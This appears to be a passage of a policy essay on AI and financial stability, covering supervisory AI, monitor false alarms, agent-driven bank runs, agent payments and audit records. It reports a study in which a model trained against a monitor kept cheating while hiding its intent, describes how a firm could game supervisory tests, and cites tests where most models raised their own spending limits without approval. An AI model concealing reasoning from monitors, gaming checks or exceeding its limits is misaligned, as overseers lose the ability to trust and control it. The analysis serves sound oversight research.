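In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (Naked Capitalism, 2024), Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann propose that authorities run their own AI and connect it to the firms' systems. The connection would be an application programming interface, a set of rules that lets programs exchange requests securely.

Suppose the authority's system asks 20 banks' systems what they would do if government bonds fell by 1% within an hour. Each would sell £500 million, which no bank's own risk manager would find alarming, but together they would sell £10 billion. The authority's system estimates that sales on this scale would lower the price by another 2%, and asks again with a fall of 3%. After a few rounds, it finds either a price at which the selling stops or a downward spiral. The banks might not have to hand over their positions,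 according to *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025), slides for a conference on banking supervision. During a crisis, officials could use the same links to test different rescues, such as lending more cash or temporarily relaxing a rule, before choosing one.

He also proposes ways to address the authorities' weaknesses. Several authorities could train a model together by federated learning, where each trains on its own confidential data and shares only the resulting model weights. They could outsource systems that they can't build, though they would then depend on a supplier and learn less themselves. Firms would report which models they use, major updates, incidents and signs that many of them rely on the same vendor.

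Danielsson's most radical proposal is for central banks to set up emergency support that starts automatically when, say, a price falls by a set amount, because a bank's AI might act before its chief executive can call the central bank. If the central bank is known to step in at a fall of 10%, firms' systems have nothing to gain from a strategy that pays only if prices fall by 20%. The trigger is another limit that people set in advance, and a badly chosen one would encourage firms to take more risk at the public's expense.

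### Faster feedback and a copy of the system

Michael Hsu, who until February 2025 ran the US agency that supervises national banks, describes bank supervision as a feedback mechanism that has become too slow in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which Danielsson directs. An examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, and supervisors mostly set their priorities once a year. Hsu would automate the checking of documents and routine requirements, have staff follow risk reports continuously, and save full examinations for serious matters such as banks that stand out from the rest. He calls this "cybernetic", after Norbert Wiener's term for the science of control and communication. Shortening the feedback loop from a year to a few weeks would be a big improvement, but it would still be too slow to deal with an agent that goes wrong within hours.

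In her Sintra speech, Breeden went further and cited another piece by Hsu, *Cybernetic Financial Stability Monitoring*. She suggested that AI agents could combine many kinds of data to work out how present conditions might turn into a crisis, potentially with a "digital twin" of the financial system. A digital twin is a computer model that its operators keep matched to a real system, such as a jet engine. Earlier research simulated interacting agents in invented markets, whereas a twin would need to start from what real banks and funds hold today.

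| System | What it would observe | What it could do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge inside a firm | One firm's proposed trades and the reasons for them | Block a trade or refer it | Write its instructions and decide the referred cases |
| Danielsson's links | Firms' answers to hypothetical shocks | Test compliance, add up the answers, compare rescues | Choose a rescue |
| Hsu's automated monitoring | Banks' documents and routine reports | Flag gaps | Examine the banks that matter most |
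| Breeden's digital twin | A simulated copy of the system | Produce warnings and scenarios | Decide which are plausible and act on them |

Only the judge would act at anything near the speed of trading. The other three would help officials prepare, which may be where they are most useful.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

If a monitor checks a million normal events a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 10,000 false alarms. If there are also ten real cases of abuse that day and the monitor catches nine, about one alarm in 1,100 is real. At five minutes an alarm, a firm would need about 104 people working eight-hour days to review them all.

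Another model could check the alarms. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of normal events and catches 90% of real cases. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Real cases among them | Staff at five minutes an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,009 | 9 | 104 |
| Another model checks the alarms, with unrelated errors | 108 | 8 | 1 |
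| Another model checks the alarms and repeats half the errors | 5,008 | 8 | 52 |

The middle row is a great success, and it costs about one extra missed case a day. The last row still fills an office.

False alarms are a bigger problem for financial crises because crises are so rare. Danielsson estimates that one occurs about every 43 years. At that rate, a detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each trading day would raise more than 100 false alarms for each real crisis. It would also have few past crises to learn from, and Danielsson thinks each one is unique in its details. He calls this wrong-way risk, because AI has the least knowledge to draw on when the authorities need it most.

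False alarms cause damage if machines act on them. Danielsson warns that a lower threshold for action can lead many firms to leave the market early and at the same time. Firms' own safety thresholds had a similar effect in the flash crash.

### When the watcher shares the agent's mistakes

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Firms would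 normally want a capable model as judge, but capable models are the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

For example, an AI judge that relied on any of the three models misled by Wang and Saxena's fake headline might well have approved the sale.

Danielsson has the same worry about the authorities. Most can't build a model as good as the best commercial ones, so they have to choose between running weaker models themselves and using the same products as the firms. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception. A supervisor's job is to find what no single firm can see, but if she uses the same model as the firms, she has the same blind spot. When every firm's report matches her own analysis, she may take the agreement as evidence that the analysis is right.

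This objection is strongest against a judge that gets the same information as the agent and answers the same question. A judge that has to find the story on the company's own website before approving a sale would have caught the fake headline, even if the judge and the agent came from the same supplier. Authorities have an advantage here because they hold data about many firms that none of those firms has. In the bond example, adding up 20 answers revealed the danger, and that takes no special intelligence.

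### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Baker and colleagues then trained the model to avoid the monitor's objections. With enough training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its written reasoning, so the monitor lost the evidence that had made it so effective.

A bank could produce the same result unintentionally. If its engineers retrain a trading agent whenever the judge flags its behavior, they teach it to avoid being flagged, without necessarily teaching it to avoid misconduct. A link to the supervisor creates a similar problem. A bank that receives thousands of test questions learns what the supervisor looks for, and a dishonest bank could answer them with a well-behaved model while trading with another.

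As a defence, authorities can compare a system's answers with what it does when a similar shock really occurs, and they can vary the questions. The bank that insured against a rise in gold passed one published test, but it would have had trouble passing ten thousand unpublished ones, which an authority's own AI could run with little effort. However, a supervisor who keeps her tests secret will find it harder to show that she treats all banks alike, and a bank that fails can reasonably ask what it did wrong.

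Danielsson argues against making firms open up their models, because the explanations a model gives afterwards are often incorrect and publishing its workings would help competitors and attackers. He considers questions about behaviour more promising, though they work only if the system that answers is the one that trades. He suspects that financial institutions themselves don't know how they will react to extreme stress (Danielsson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*).

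### What regulators actually use

Regulators are not yet close to doing this. In IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), most of the members who answered its survey said they did not use AI to support their monitoring. A few used it to find unusual patterns in routine data or to scan public filings, and only a few had real-time tools, including some that analyse trading behaviour.

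In a separate IOSCO survey from early 2025, which 49 authorities answered, half had a dedicated budget for supervisory technology and 86% rated cyber and data security risks as a high or critical barrier, according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026). Only 4% worried about making staff redundant. Regulators intend these tools to complement people, and many may already be short of staff, as Structured Retail Products' *IOSCO highlights expanding role of supervisory technology* lists funding gaps and skills shortages among their concerns. Adoption has probably grown since the survey. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December 2026 that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

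IOSCO's account of the tools gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and Starling Insights' summary of the technology survey covers motives, budgets and barriers but not results, so neither shows how well the tools work. The case for AI as a market supervisor therefore rests on argument and on experiments from other fields. An authority could publish both rates without revealing how its tool works, and those rates would be more useful for judging Danielsson's proposals than another survey of adoption.

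### Who checks the judge?

If a model needs a judge, the judge presumably needs one too, and so on without end. People can end the series by testing the judge themselves. They have time to do this because the judge changes far less often than the market. For example, they can plant known cases of abuse in a copy of the firm's order records. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for that kind of abuse is probably between 82% and 95%. The test doesn't measure how well the judge detects kinds of abuse that nobody thought to plant, so firms still need hard limits that don't depend on any model.

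Not everyone tests the monitoring systems they already have. IOSCO's review of how regulators watch their markets found that five jurisdictions either had no formal requirement to review their surveillance or could not show that they had reviewed it effectively. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies have said their guidance on managing model risk "does not apply to generative or agentic AI", so it does not cover a bank's language-model judge.

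Unlike a compliance officer, who can lose her career for approving a fraud, an AI judge has nothing to lose. The motive that meaningful oversight requires therefore has to come from the people who choose the judge, test it and can switch it off. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance in June said firms could consider treating AI agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the idea and warned that agents "do not reason like humans", according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

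Those people also have to decide in advance what happens when the judge stops working. If the firm's software blocks every order, an outage at one AI supplier could halt trading at every firm that rents its judge from that supplier. If the software lets orders through, anyone can get a bad trade past the judge by crashing it. A firm could compromise by letting agents reduce their positions, up to a fixed size, until a person arrives.

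## Where can people still decide in monetary policy, bank runs and payments?

A central bank's decision on interest rates waits until people have met. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets rates at the US Federal Reserve, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each normally meet eight times a year. Members have time to read, argue and ask staff to rerun a forecast. The danger is that they rely on a model's forecast instead of forming their own view. Bank deposits can leave much faster than a committee can meet, and an instant payment takes seconds.

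### What central banks use AI for

Most of the AI in monetary policy supplies the committee with information. Official figures for economic output arrive weeks after the period they describe, so central banks estimate current conditions from data already available, such as card spending and business surveys, a practice called nowcasting. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 governments by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives several examples of AI in use. In one, a program sorts social media messages about prices by whether they point to higher inflation, lower inflation or neither, and the daily balance serves as a measure of expected inflation. BIS researchers also retrained open language models on thousands of central bankers' speeches and papers, which raised the models' accuracy with monetary terminology from roughly 50–60%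 to about 90%.

Other systems draft documents. Giuseppe Bruno of the Bank of Italy built an "inflation reporter" from four agents that work in sequence. The first downloads monthly inflation figures for Germany, France, Italy and Spain from the European Central Bank, and the second checks them for gaps and outliers. The third looks for trends and differences between the countries, and the last produces charts and a written brief. The system records the source and time of every figure, so an economist can check the brief in a few minutes. Bruno intends it to support economists' judgement, and it is a good candidate for that role because its mistakes are easy to find.

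Language models' forecasting ability is hard to test on past data. In *AI and the Fed*, Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025) report that language models have predicted inflation better than traditional methods in some tests. They also describe an experiment that used a language model to simulate the whole US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the real ones, especially for more distant dates. But a model trained on text from 2024 may have read what inflation was in 2022, so its "forecast" for 2022 is weak evidence that it can predict inflation. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson accept that only forecasts of events after a model's training can settle the matter, and that this will take time. A trial that began today would cover eight FOMC decisions in a year.

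A good forecast can still make a committee worse at its job. Suppose each of n members has a view of next year's inflation that typically misses by σ, and the committee acts on the average view. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, the average typically misses by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose a monetary policy committee has nine members, as the Bank of England's does, and each typically misses by one percentage point. If their errors are unrelated, their average typically misses by only 0.33 points. If they all rely on one model and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.9, the average misses by 0.95 points, which is hardly better than one member alone. The model would have to be much more accurate than any single member to make up for this.

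Committees had this problem before language models. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that the Bank put less weight on its central forecast and also publish alternative scenarios. Committee members could also write down their own forecasts before seeing the model's, which would take almost no effort.

Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, distinguish between AI copilots, which help staff with their work, and AI agents, which carry out specific tasks in their place. Central banks already use copilots every day. Bell and colleagues think agents could transform the work over the next decade, but human oversight will remain essential. The distinction is useful for managing staff but protects human control over decisions less than it seems to, because a copilot that drafts the only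 forecast the committee reads may influence the interest rate more than an agent that files payment records.

In *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) at the Bank of Canada suggest that AI agents might one day collect and check the data on payments between banks. People would at first handle the complex or ambiguous cases, then help the agents learn to deal with new kinds of anomaly. This is sensible, though staff who no longer see routine data may find it harder to recognise anomalies.

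### Simulated committees

In *MiniFed* (2024), Sungil Seok and colleagues gave language-model agents the profiles of FOMC members, supplied them with economic data and had them discuss the interest rate and vote. The researchers report that the simulation predicted the Fed's rate accurately and that the agents behaved much like the people they represented.

Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2025) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee's July 2025 meeting in two ways, once with language models deliberating as individual members and once with a statistical model of voting. Under ordinary conditions, both produced rates close to the 4.25–4.5% that the real committee kept. Adding political pressure to the scenario made the simulated members dissent more.

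Central bank staff could prepare by changing one fact in such a simulation, for example by adding a large downward revision to employment, and seeing which arguments come up. The simulation is flawed as a way of choosing the rate because researchers judge the simulated committee by how closely it matches the real one, so a perfect score means that it would repeat the real one's mistakes. The models were also trained on years of members' speeches and published transcripts, and nobody knows how they would behave in a situation that those members never discussed.

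### A formula for the interest rate

Economists argued about handing this decision to a formula long before AI. The best-known candidate is the rule that the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain. The first 2 is the inflation target, and the second is the rate, after inflation, that Taylor took to be normal. In early March 2020, the latest inflation figure was about 1.8%. If output was at its sustainable level, y was zero, and the rule gave

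i = 1.8 + 0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 2 = 3.7%

The Fed's rate was then between 1.5% and 1.75%, and by 15 March the committee had cut it almost to zero. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson use this as an example of judgement rightly overriding a formula. The formula's inputs described the economy in January and February, but the committee knew that a pandemic was about to shut much of it down.

Two years later, by contrast, following the rule would have led the Fed to raise rates sooner than it did. Inflation was about 6% at the start of 2022, for which the rule gives a rate of 10% if the output gap is again zero. The committee kept its rate near zero until the middle of March and then had to raise it above 5%. Few economists would have wanted a 10% rate, but many now think the Fed started too late.

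The main argument for binding policymakers to a rule is that it makes their promises believable. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a policymaker who promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise later, because a surprise cut in interest rates raises employment for a while. Firms and workers expect this and raise prices and wages, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs.

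The main argument against setting interest rates by formula is that formulas need judgement too. The output gap cannot be observed, so staff estimate it and often revise the estimate years later. An error of two percentage points in the gap moves the rate by one point. The relationships behind a formula can also change. Several central banks targeted the growth of the money supply around 1980 and gave up when its link with inflation became unreliable.

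In 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Fed to publish a rule for monetary policy but let it depart from the rule if it explained why. The bill never became law. Monetary policy committees can do much of this voluntarily, and the Fed already publishes the interest rates that several rules would produce.

A machine-learning model doesn't fit well on either side of the debate between rules and discretion. People can commit to the Taylor rule because anyone can work out on paper what it would do next month, and critics can object to the weights of 0.5 it puts on the inflation and output gaps. A committee can depart from the rule because its members answer for the result. A large model that set the rate would be about as hard to predict as a committee, and nobody could meaningfully question it afterwards. If the model were frozen and published, traders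 could run it themselves to predict its decisions, but this wouldn't make it more predictable in circumstances unlike its training data, such as a pandemic.

Central banks change interest rates every few weeks at most, so they gain almost nothing from a model's speed. Speed matters more in their other main job, keeping banks from collapsing.

### $42 billion in a day

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups, told investors on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed new capital. Its customers, many of whom knew one another or shared investors, spread the news by phone and online. The next day they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and queued withdrawals of about $100 billion for the day after. In 2008, depositors took 16 days to withdraw $19 billion from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

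The bank could borrow from the Fed only against assets it had pledged, and these were worth only about $5 billion. It tried to move more bonds to the Fed during the run but could not do so in time. By the end of 9 March, its account was overdrawn by almost $1 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the following morning, a Friday. On Sunday evening the government guaranteed all its deposits, and the Fed announced a new lending programme for other banks.

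Officials thus had one night to decide about the bank and one weekend to decide about the rest of the system. The run paused when the payment system for large transfers closed for the evening. If depositors could have sent money at any hour, officials would not have had that night.

### When software moves the deposits

No AI was involved in that run. Customers had to hear the news, worry about it and order a transfer. On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that an AI agent could skip those steps. It could notice that another account pays more interest, or that a bank looks unstable, and move its owner's money at once (Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). According to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr warned that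 if many customers used similar agents, bank runs could unfold in minutes, too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to intervene. He was speaking for himself, not for the Fed's board. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning about deposits the same month.

Depositors who leave for higher interest call for a different response from those who fear the bank will fail. BTC-Echo's *Bankansturm in Minuten*, a German article on the speech, points out that a bank could lose its deposits to higher interest rates elsewhere without a single customer panicking. The bank can stop that by paying more, and its managers can decide in advance how much more to offer. If depositors are afraid, the same offer could make matters worse because it looks desperate.

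Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that an agent will soon sweep consumers' money out of their banks. Many people do leave savings for years in accounts that pay almost nothing. Somebody with £10,000 at 0.5% who could get 4% elsewhere gives up £350 a year. But an agent needs its owner's attention only once, to set it up. Deposit insurance also makes runs less likely, because most households are covered and need not withdraw their money when a bank is in trouble.

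Companies are more likely than households to cause a fast run. Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest accounts together held about $13 billion, and insurance covered only a small part of the bank's deposits. If a few hundred corporate finance departments used software agents that watch the same news, they could empty such a bank without any household taking part.

A simple formula shows how much time a bank would have:

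T = (R + B) / w

R is the bank's cash at the central bank, B is what it can borrow there against assets it has already pledged, and w is the amount that depositors withdraw each hour. The table uses a hypothetical bank with deposits of £100 billion, cash of £20 billion and borrowing capacity of £30 billion. The bank loses 24% of its deposits in the time shown, and withdrawals then continue at the same pace. Silicon Valley Bank lost roughly that share on the first day of its run.

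| Time to lose 24% of deposits | Cash runs out after | Cash and borrowing run out after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes | 20 hours 50 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 21 minutes |

In the slow run, the pledged assets keep the bank going until the next day, when officials can act, but in the fastest run they give it about twelve minutes. Preparing to borrow helps at any speed, but when withdrawals are that fast, the bank needs either enough to pay everyone who might leave or a way to slow the withdrawals.

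### What people can arrange beforehand

A bank can pledge assets to the central bank before it needs an emergency loan, which is called pre-positioning collateral. Central bank staff then have time to check who owns the assets and how much they are worth, and to apply a haircut, a deduction that protects the lender if prices fall. The example bank could borrow its £30 billion against £12 billion of government bonds with a 5% haircut, which support £11.4 billion, and £31 billion of mortgages with a 40% haircut, which support £18.6 billion. Staff have to value the mortgages in advance because nobody can value that many during a run.

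Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed in *The End of Alchemy* (2016) that banks should pledge enough assets to cover all the money that could leave at short notice. The example bank is £50 billion short, so at a 40% haircut it would have to pledge another £83 billion of mortgages, which it probably doesn't have. It would instead have to replace some deposits with longer-term funding, which costs more, and borrowers would pay part of the difference. In January 2024 Michael Hsu, then a US bank regulator, made the more modest suggestion that larger banks should have enough cash and pledged assets to survive five days of severe withdrawals.

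With a standing lending facility, the central bank announces that it will lend to any sound bank against pledged assets at a published rate, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to offer a loan. Most rich countries have one, but banks hesitate to borrow because others may take it as a sign of trouble. The facilities also operate roughly during office hours, while instant payment systems run all night. Regular test loans would help with both problems, because a bank that borrows every month attracts little notice and its staff know which forms to send.

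Withdrawal limits can slow a bank run. In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in a model that if a bank promises to stop paying out once a certain share of depositors has withdrawn, those who don't need their money have no reason to rush. The promise works in the model because the bank knows how many people need cash. Real banks may not know this, and customers with wages to pay may rush to withdraw before a limit takes effect, causing the run it was meant to stop. From 2016, US rules let some money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts, restrict withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Lei Li, Yi Li and colleagues found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021) that in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds closer to this threshold, another example of the magnet effect. In 2023 the SEC removed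 the link between the threshold and withdrawal restrictions.

A permanent limit on what agents may move gives them no reason to hurry to withdraw money before it takes effect. If 2.5 million customers each keep £8,000 at a bank and let agents manage it, the agents could remove £20 billion in a day. With a cap of £1,000 per customer per day, they could remove £2.5 billion, and any customer could still move more by confirming it herself. Business accounts drove the run on Silicon Valley Bank, and the cap would do little about those because companies need to make large payments. A bank could instead offer companies a better interest rate if they agree to give notice of very large transfers.

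The furthest-reaching option is Danielsson's proposal for automatic emergency support, which would let the central bank respond as fast as the agents do. The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A bank that is sure of a loan can hold riskier assets, and its depositors can stop caring whether it does. An automatic loan can also go to a bank already insolvent. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's unrecorded losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were almost as large as its capital. Lending it enough to pay the first $142 billion of withdrawals would have let the quickest customers leave without a loss and left the deposit insurer with a larger loss on what remained.

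Haircuts deal with some of this, because they require a bank to pledge assets worth more than the loan. The programme the Fed opened in March 2023 gave up that protection by lending against the full face value of bonds whose market price had fallen. Interest that rises with the size of the loan would also discourage careless use. A short term is probably the most useful safeguard. If automatic loans last only until the next morning, software handles the first ten minutes, and officials have the night to decide whether to renew the loan, sell the bank or close it, which is about as long as they had with Silicon Valley Bank.

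### Ten seconds to pay

EU law requires an instant payment in euros to reach the recipient's bank account within ten seconds, at any hour, and moves human decisions and slow checks outside those ten seconds. Banks must check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening each payment. Only software handles the payment after the payer confirms it. Before that, her bank tells her whether the recipient's name matches the account number. She can also set her own limit per payment or per day.

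Fraud-detection software can easily block too many payments. According to the BIS, banks still mostly use fixed rules to detect money laundering, such as an alert for any large cash deposit, and it is not uncommon for 95% or more of those alerts to be false. If 95% of the payments a bank blocked were false alarms, it would stop 19 honest payments for each suspicious one. Criminals can also avoid a fixed threshold by splitting a sum into many small transfers, and a bank cannot see the parts that pass through other banks. Machine learning may do better, but a model that decides in under a second has little evidence of fraud when a frightened customer sends her savings to a fraudster, because she authorised the payment herself.

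Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than the normal limit while they contact the customer or the police. This gives them time to talk to the customer, which may be the only way to persuade someone that the "bank employee" on the phone is a criminal. Banks also have a motive to use this power, since they now have to refund most victims of such frauds, up to £85,000 each. Honest customers also lose out, for example when a bank delays the deposit on a house, so the method works only if software picks out very few payments.

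### Permission for an agent to spend

When a bank holds a payment and calls the customer, it assumes that she ordered it herself. Barr said that large banks already find AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank can't establish whether the agent is genuine or whether the customer agreed, according to Infobae, and CNA reports the same warning. He named no banks and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. If a bank blocks every unknown agent, it turns away customers who want to use one, but if it lets them all in, a thief can pose as an agent.

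Barr asked for strict authentication, technical limits on what an agent can do, and explicit consent for each specific action. That consent requirement is hard to reconcile with Breeden's view that a person can't realistically approve everything agents do. In her Sintra speech she left open how customers should give secure consent, especially when it covers many purchases, and who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. She also worried that every technology firm and payment system would develop its own way for agents to pay, leaving customers locked into one. The British Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules should change.

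One way to reconcile the two is to treat a narrow standing instruction as consent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, takes roughly this approach. If the customer is present, she signs the finished shopping basket, with its price. If she isn't, she signs an instruction beforehand that sets out what the agent may buy and on what terms. The signature is cryptographic, so the shop and the bank can check that nobody has altered the instruction. For example, she might allow up to £60 a week on groceries from two named shops until the end of December. The bank's software could then reject a payment of £61, or one to a third shop, in a few milliseconds without any information about how the agent makes its choices.

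This doesn't settle who pays if the agent spends £55 on the wrong food, such as forty jars of olives. Every payment was within the customer's instruction, so she consented in one sense, though she would not have agreed to that purchase. A right to a refund for a short period, as with direct debits in many countries, would give her time to judge what the agent bought.

As with trading agents, spending limits have to be out of the agent's reach. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from Circle, a company that issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Nine of them could raise their own spending limits without a person agreeing, according to BTC-Echo. Barr cited how some models treated safeguards as obstacles to get around. The test covered only one company's wallets, and a limit that a bank enforces on its own computers would be harder to change. BTC-Echo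 also reports that, by Chainalysis's count, AI systems had already started more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment method from the cryptocurrency firm Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models, so the losses from broken limits have presumably been small.

### An agent in charge of a bank's cash

Banks also pay each other, in far larger amounts. Throughout the day a bank's treasury staff decide which payments to send now and which to hold back, because each one uses cash that the bank may need later. In *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), a BIS working paper, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested whether a language model could do this job. They asked one of ChatGPT's reasoning models, which had no special training in the task, what to do in situations with sudden cash shortages and payments of different urgency.

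The trade-off is easy to see in a small example. A bank has £10 million left and two payments of £1 million waiting. There is a chance p that an urgent payment of £10 million will arrive within the hour. Holding back the small payments costs £100 in inconvenience, while failing to make the urgent one costs £20,000. The bank should wait if

p × £20,000 > £100

which means if p is above 0.5%. Treasury staff rarely write this down, but they keep a reserve for the same reason.

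Aldasoro and Desai found that the model behaved much as a careful cash manager would. It kept a precautionary reserve, put urgent payments first when cash was tight, and balanced the cost of delay against the use of cash. They conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management and discuss the safeguards that supervisors might need. The finding is plausible, since the task is simple and has clear goals. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the model would perform in a bank's daily operations, where it would face thousands of payments and faulty data and have to be right every time. The model also only made recommendations, so its mistakes lost no money.

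The experiment looked at one bank's decisions, but cash management also depends on what other banks do. Suppose two banks each owe the other £100 million and each has £50 million in cash. If both wait for the other to pay first, neither payment goes through, although the debts cancel out. Cautious agents at every bank could cause this gridlock more often than people do, because a treasurer who is waiting for a payment can ring the other bank and ask. Britain's system for large payments, CHAPS, already has rules on how much of the day's total each bank should have sent by certain times. An agent that hoarded cash would break those rules within hours, and a treasurer would still have the afternoon to correct it.

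## What records and legal duties let people hold firms to account afterwards?

If a payment agent holds too much cash, a treasurer can correct it the same afternoon. But when a trading system causes damage in seconds, people can only work out afterwards what happened and who should answer for it. To do that, they need records that show the order of events and laws that make somebody responsible.

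### Putting events in order

Suppose a large sale of share index futures in Chicago prompts a firm's program in New Jersey, where the main US share exchanges keep their computers, to sell shares. The fastest signals cover the distance in about 4 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). If the New Jersey firm's clock is 10 milliseconds slow, its records put the share sale about 6 milliseconds before the futures sale that caused it, and an investigator may blame the wrong market.

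Regulators limit how far a firm's clock may stray from official time. If each clock can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, an investigator can be sure which of two events at different firms came first only if their recorded times differ by more than 2ε.

| Whose clock | Permitted error (ε) | Gap needed to be sure of the order (2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders in the EU | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
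| Most other automated trading in the EU | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| Traders in the EU who deal by voice | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| US brokers | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |

In London, races to trade on an outdated quote most often last 5 to 10 microseconds, which is too short for the firms' own clocks to show who moved first, even under the strictest clock-accuracy rule. An investigator has to use the exchange's log, which numbers messages as they arrive. US brokers' clocks may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, 500 times the limit for US exchanges. If two brokers act within 100 milliseconds of each other, their timestamps alone can't establish who acted first. Knight's router made about 150 trades, on average, in that much time.

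### Orders that never traded

In April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of contributing to the crash with a program that placed large orders to sell E-mini futures slightly above the best price. The program kept moving the orders as the price changed, so they hardly ever traded. But they made other traders think many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC, his orders made up a fifth or more of the waiting sell orders for part of the afternoon of the crash.

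Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. A judge sentenced him to a year's home confinement in 2020. Economists still dispute how much his orders contributed to the 2010 flash crash. The SEC and CFTC staff did not mention him in their report on the crash, which they published nearly five months after it. A record of completed trades would have shown little of his spoofing, so investigators need records of cancelled orders too.

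EU rules now require high-frequency traders to record every order as soon as they send it, including orders they later cancel, and to keep the records for five years. Firms must also label their orders and trades with codes for the person or program that decided to buy or sell and the person or program that carried out the decision. If a fund manager decides to sell and a program splits the sale into smaller orders, her code goes in one field and the program's in the other. If several people decide together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it chose beforehand.

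An algorithm's label must be unique to its code or trading strategy, which works well for a program that follows fixed rules. But a model that keeps learning can change its behaviour every day while its recorded code and strategy stay the same, so an investigator who follows the label may find a model that no longer behaves as it did on the day of the fault.

### One file for the whole American market

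After the 2010 crash, investigators had to collect records in different formats from many exchanges and firms. No single record followed a customer's order from the broker through several exchanges. The SEC responded in 2012 by ordering the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order in US shares and share options. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. They must report each order's arrival, routing, changes, cancellation and trades by the following morning, so officials can then trace one customer's order across every exchange it reached.

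The trail doesn't cover futures, so it would include neither Sarao's orders nor the mutual fund group's sale of E-mini contracts, which the official account put at the centre of the crash.

The exchanges expected the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of US stock and options trading, to cost about $37 million to $55 million a year to run. By 2024 its yearly budget was about $250 million, much of it for storing and processing hundreds of billions of records a day. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that split the cost equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Brokers objected that the exchanges could pass their third on to brokers, and a federal appeals court threw out the plan in July 2025.

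Privacy has been as contentious as cost. Critics argue that the government shouldn't collect the trades of millions of investors who aren't suspected of anything, and that the database would attract hackers. In 2020 the SEC let brokers leave out social security numbers and full dates of birth, and in February 2025 it let them leave out names, addresses and years of birth too. Customers now appear as codes, and an official who needs a name can ask the broker. This makes little difference when officials are trying to explain a crash, since they can use the codes to trace each customer's sales. It probably slows insider-trading cases more, because investigators look for personal connections between traders.

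Complete records reduce the months investigators spend collecting data, but they may not shorten the debate about causes. Officials had detailed records of the Treasury market's upheaval in 2014, yet after nine months they still couldn't attribute it to a single cause.

### What to keep about an AI agent

If a fund's AI agent sells 40,000 shares at 10:04 because of a fake headline, the order records show the sale. An engineer could repeat an ordinary program's decision exactly from its code and the market data, but for an agent built on a language model, the firm needs to have kept more than the code and market data.

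| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version and settings | Whether the supplier had changed the model since the firm tested it |
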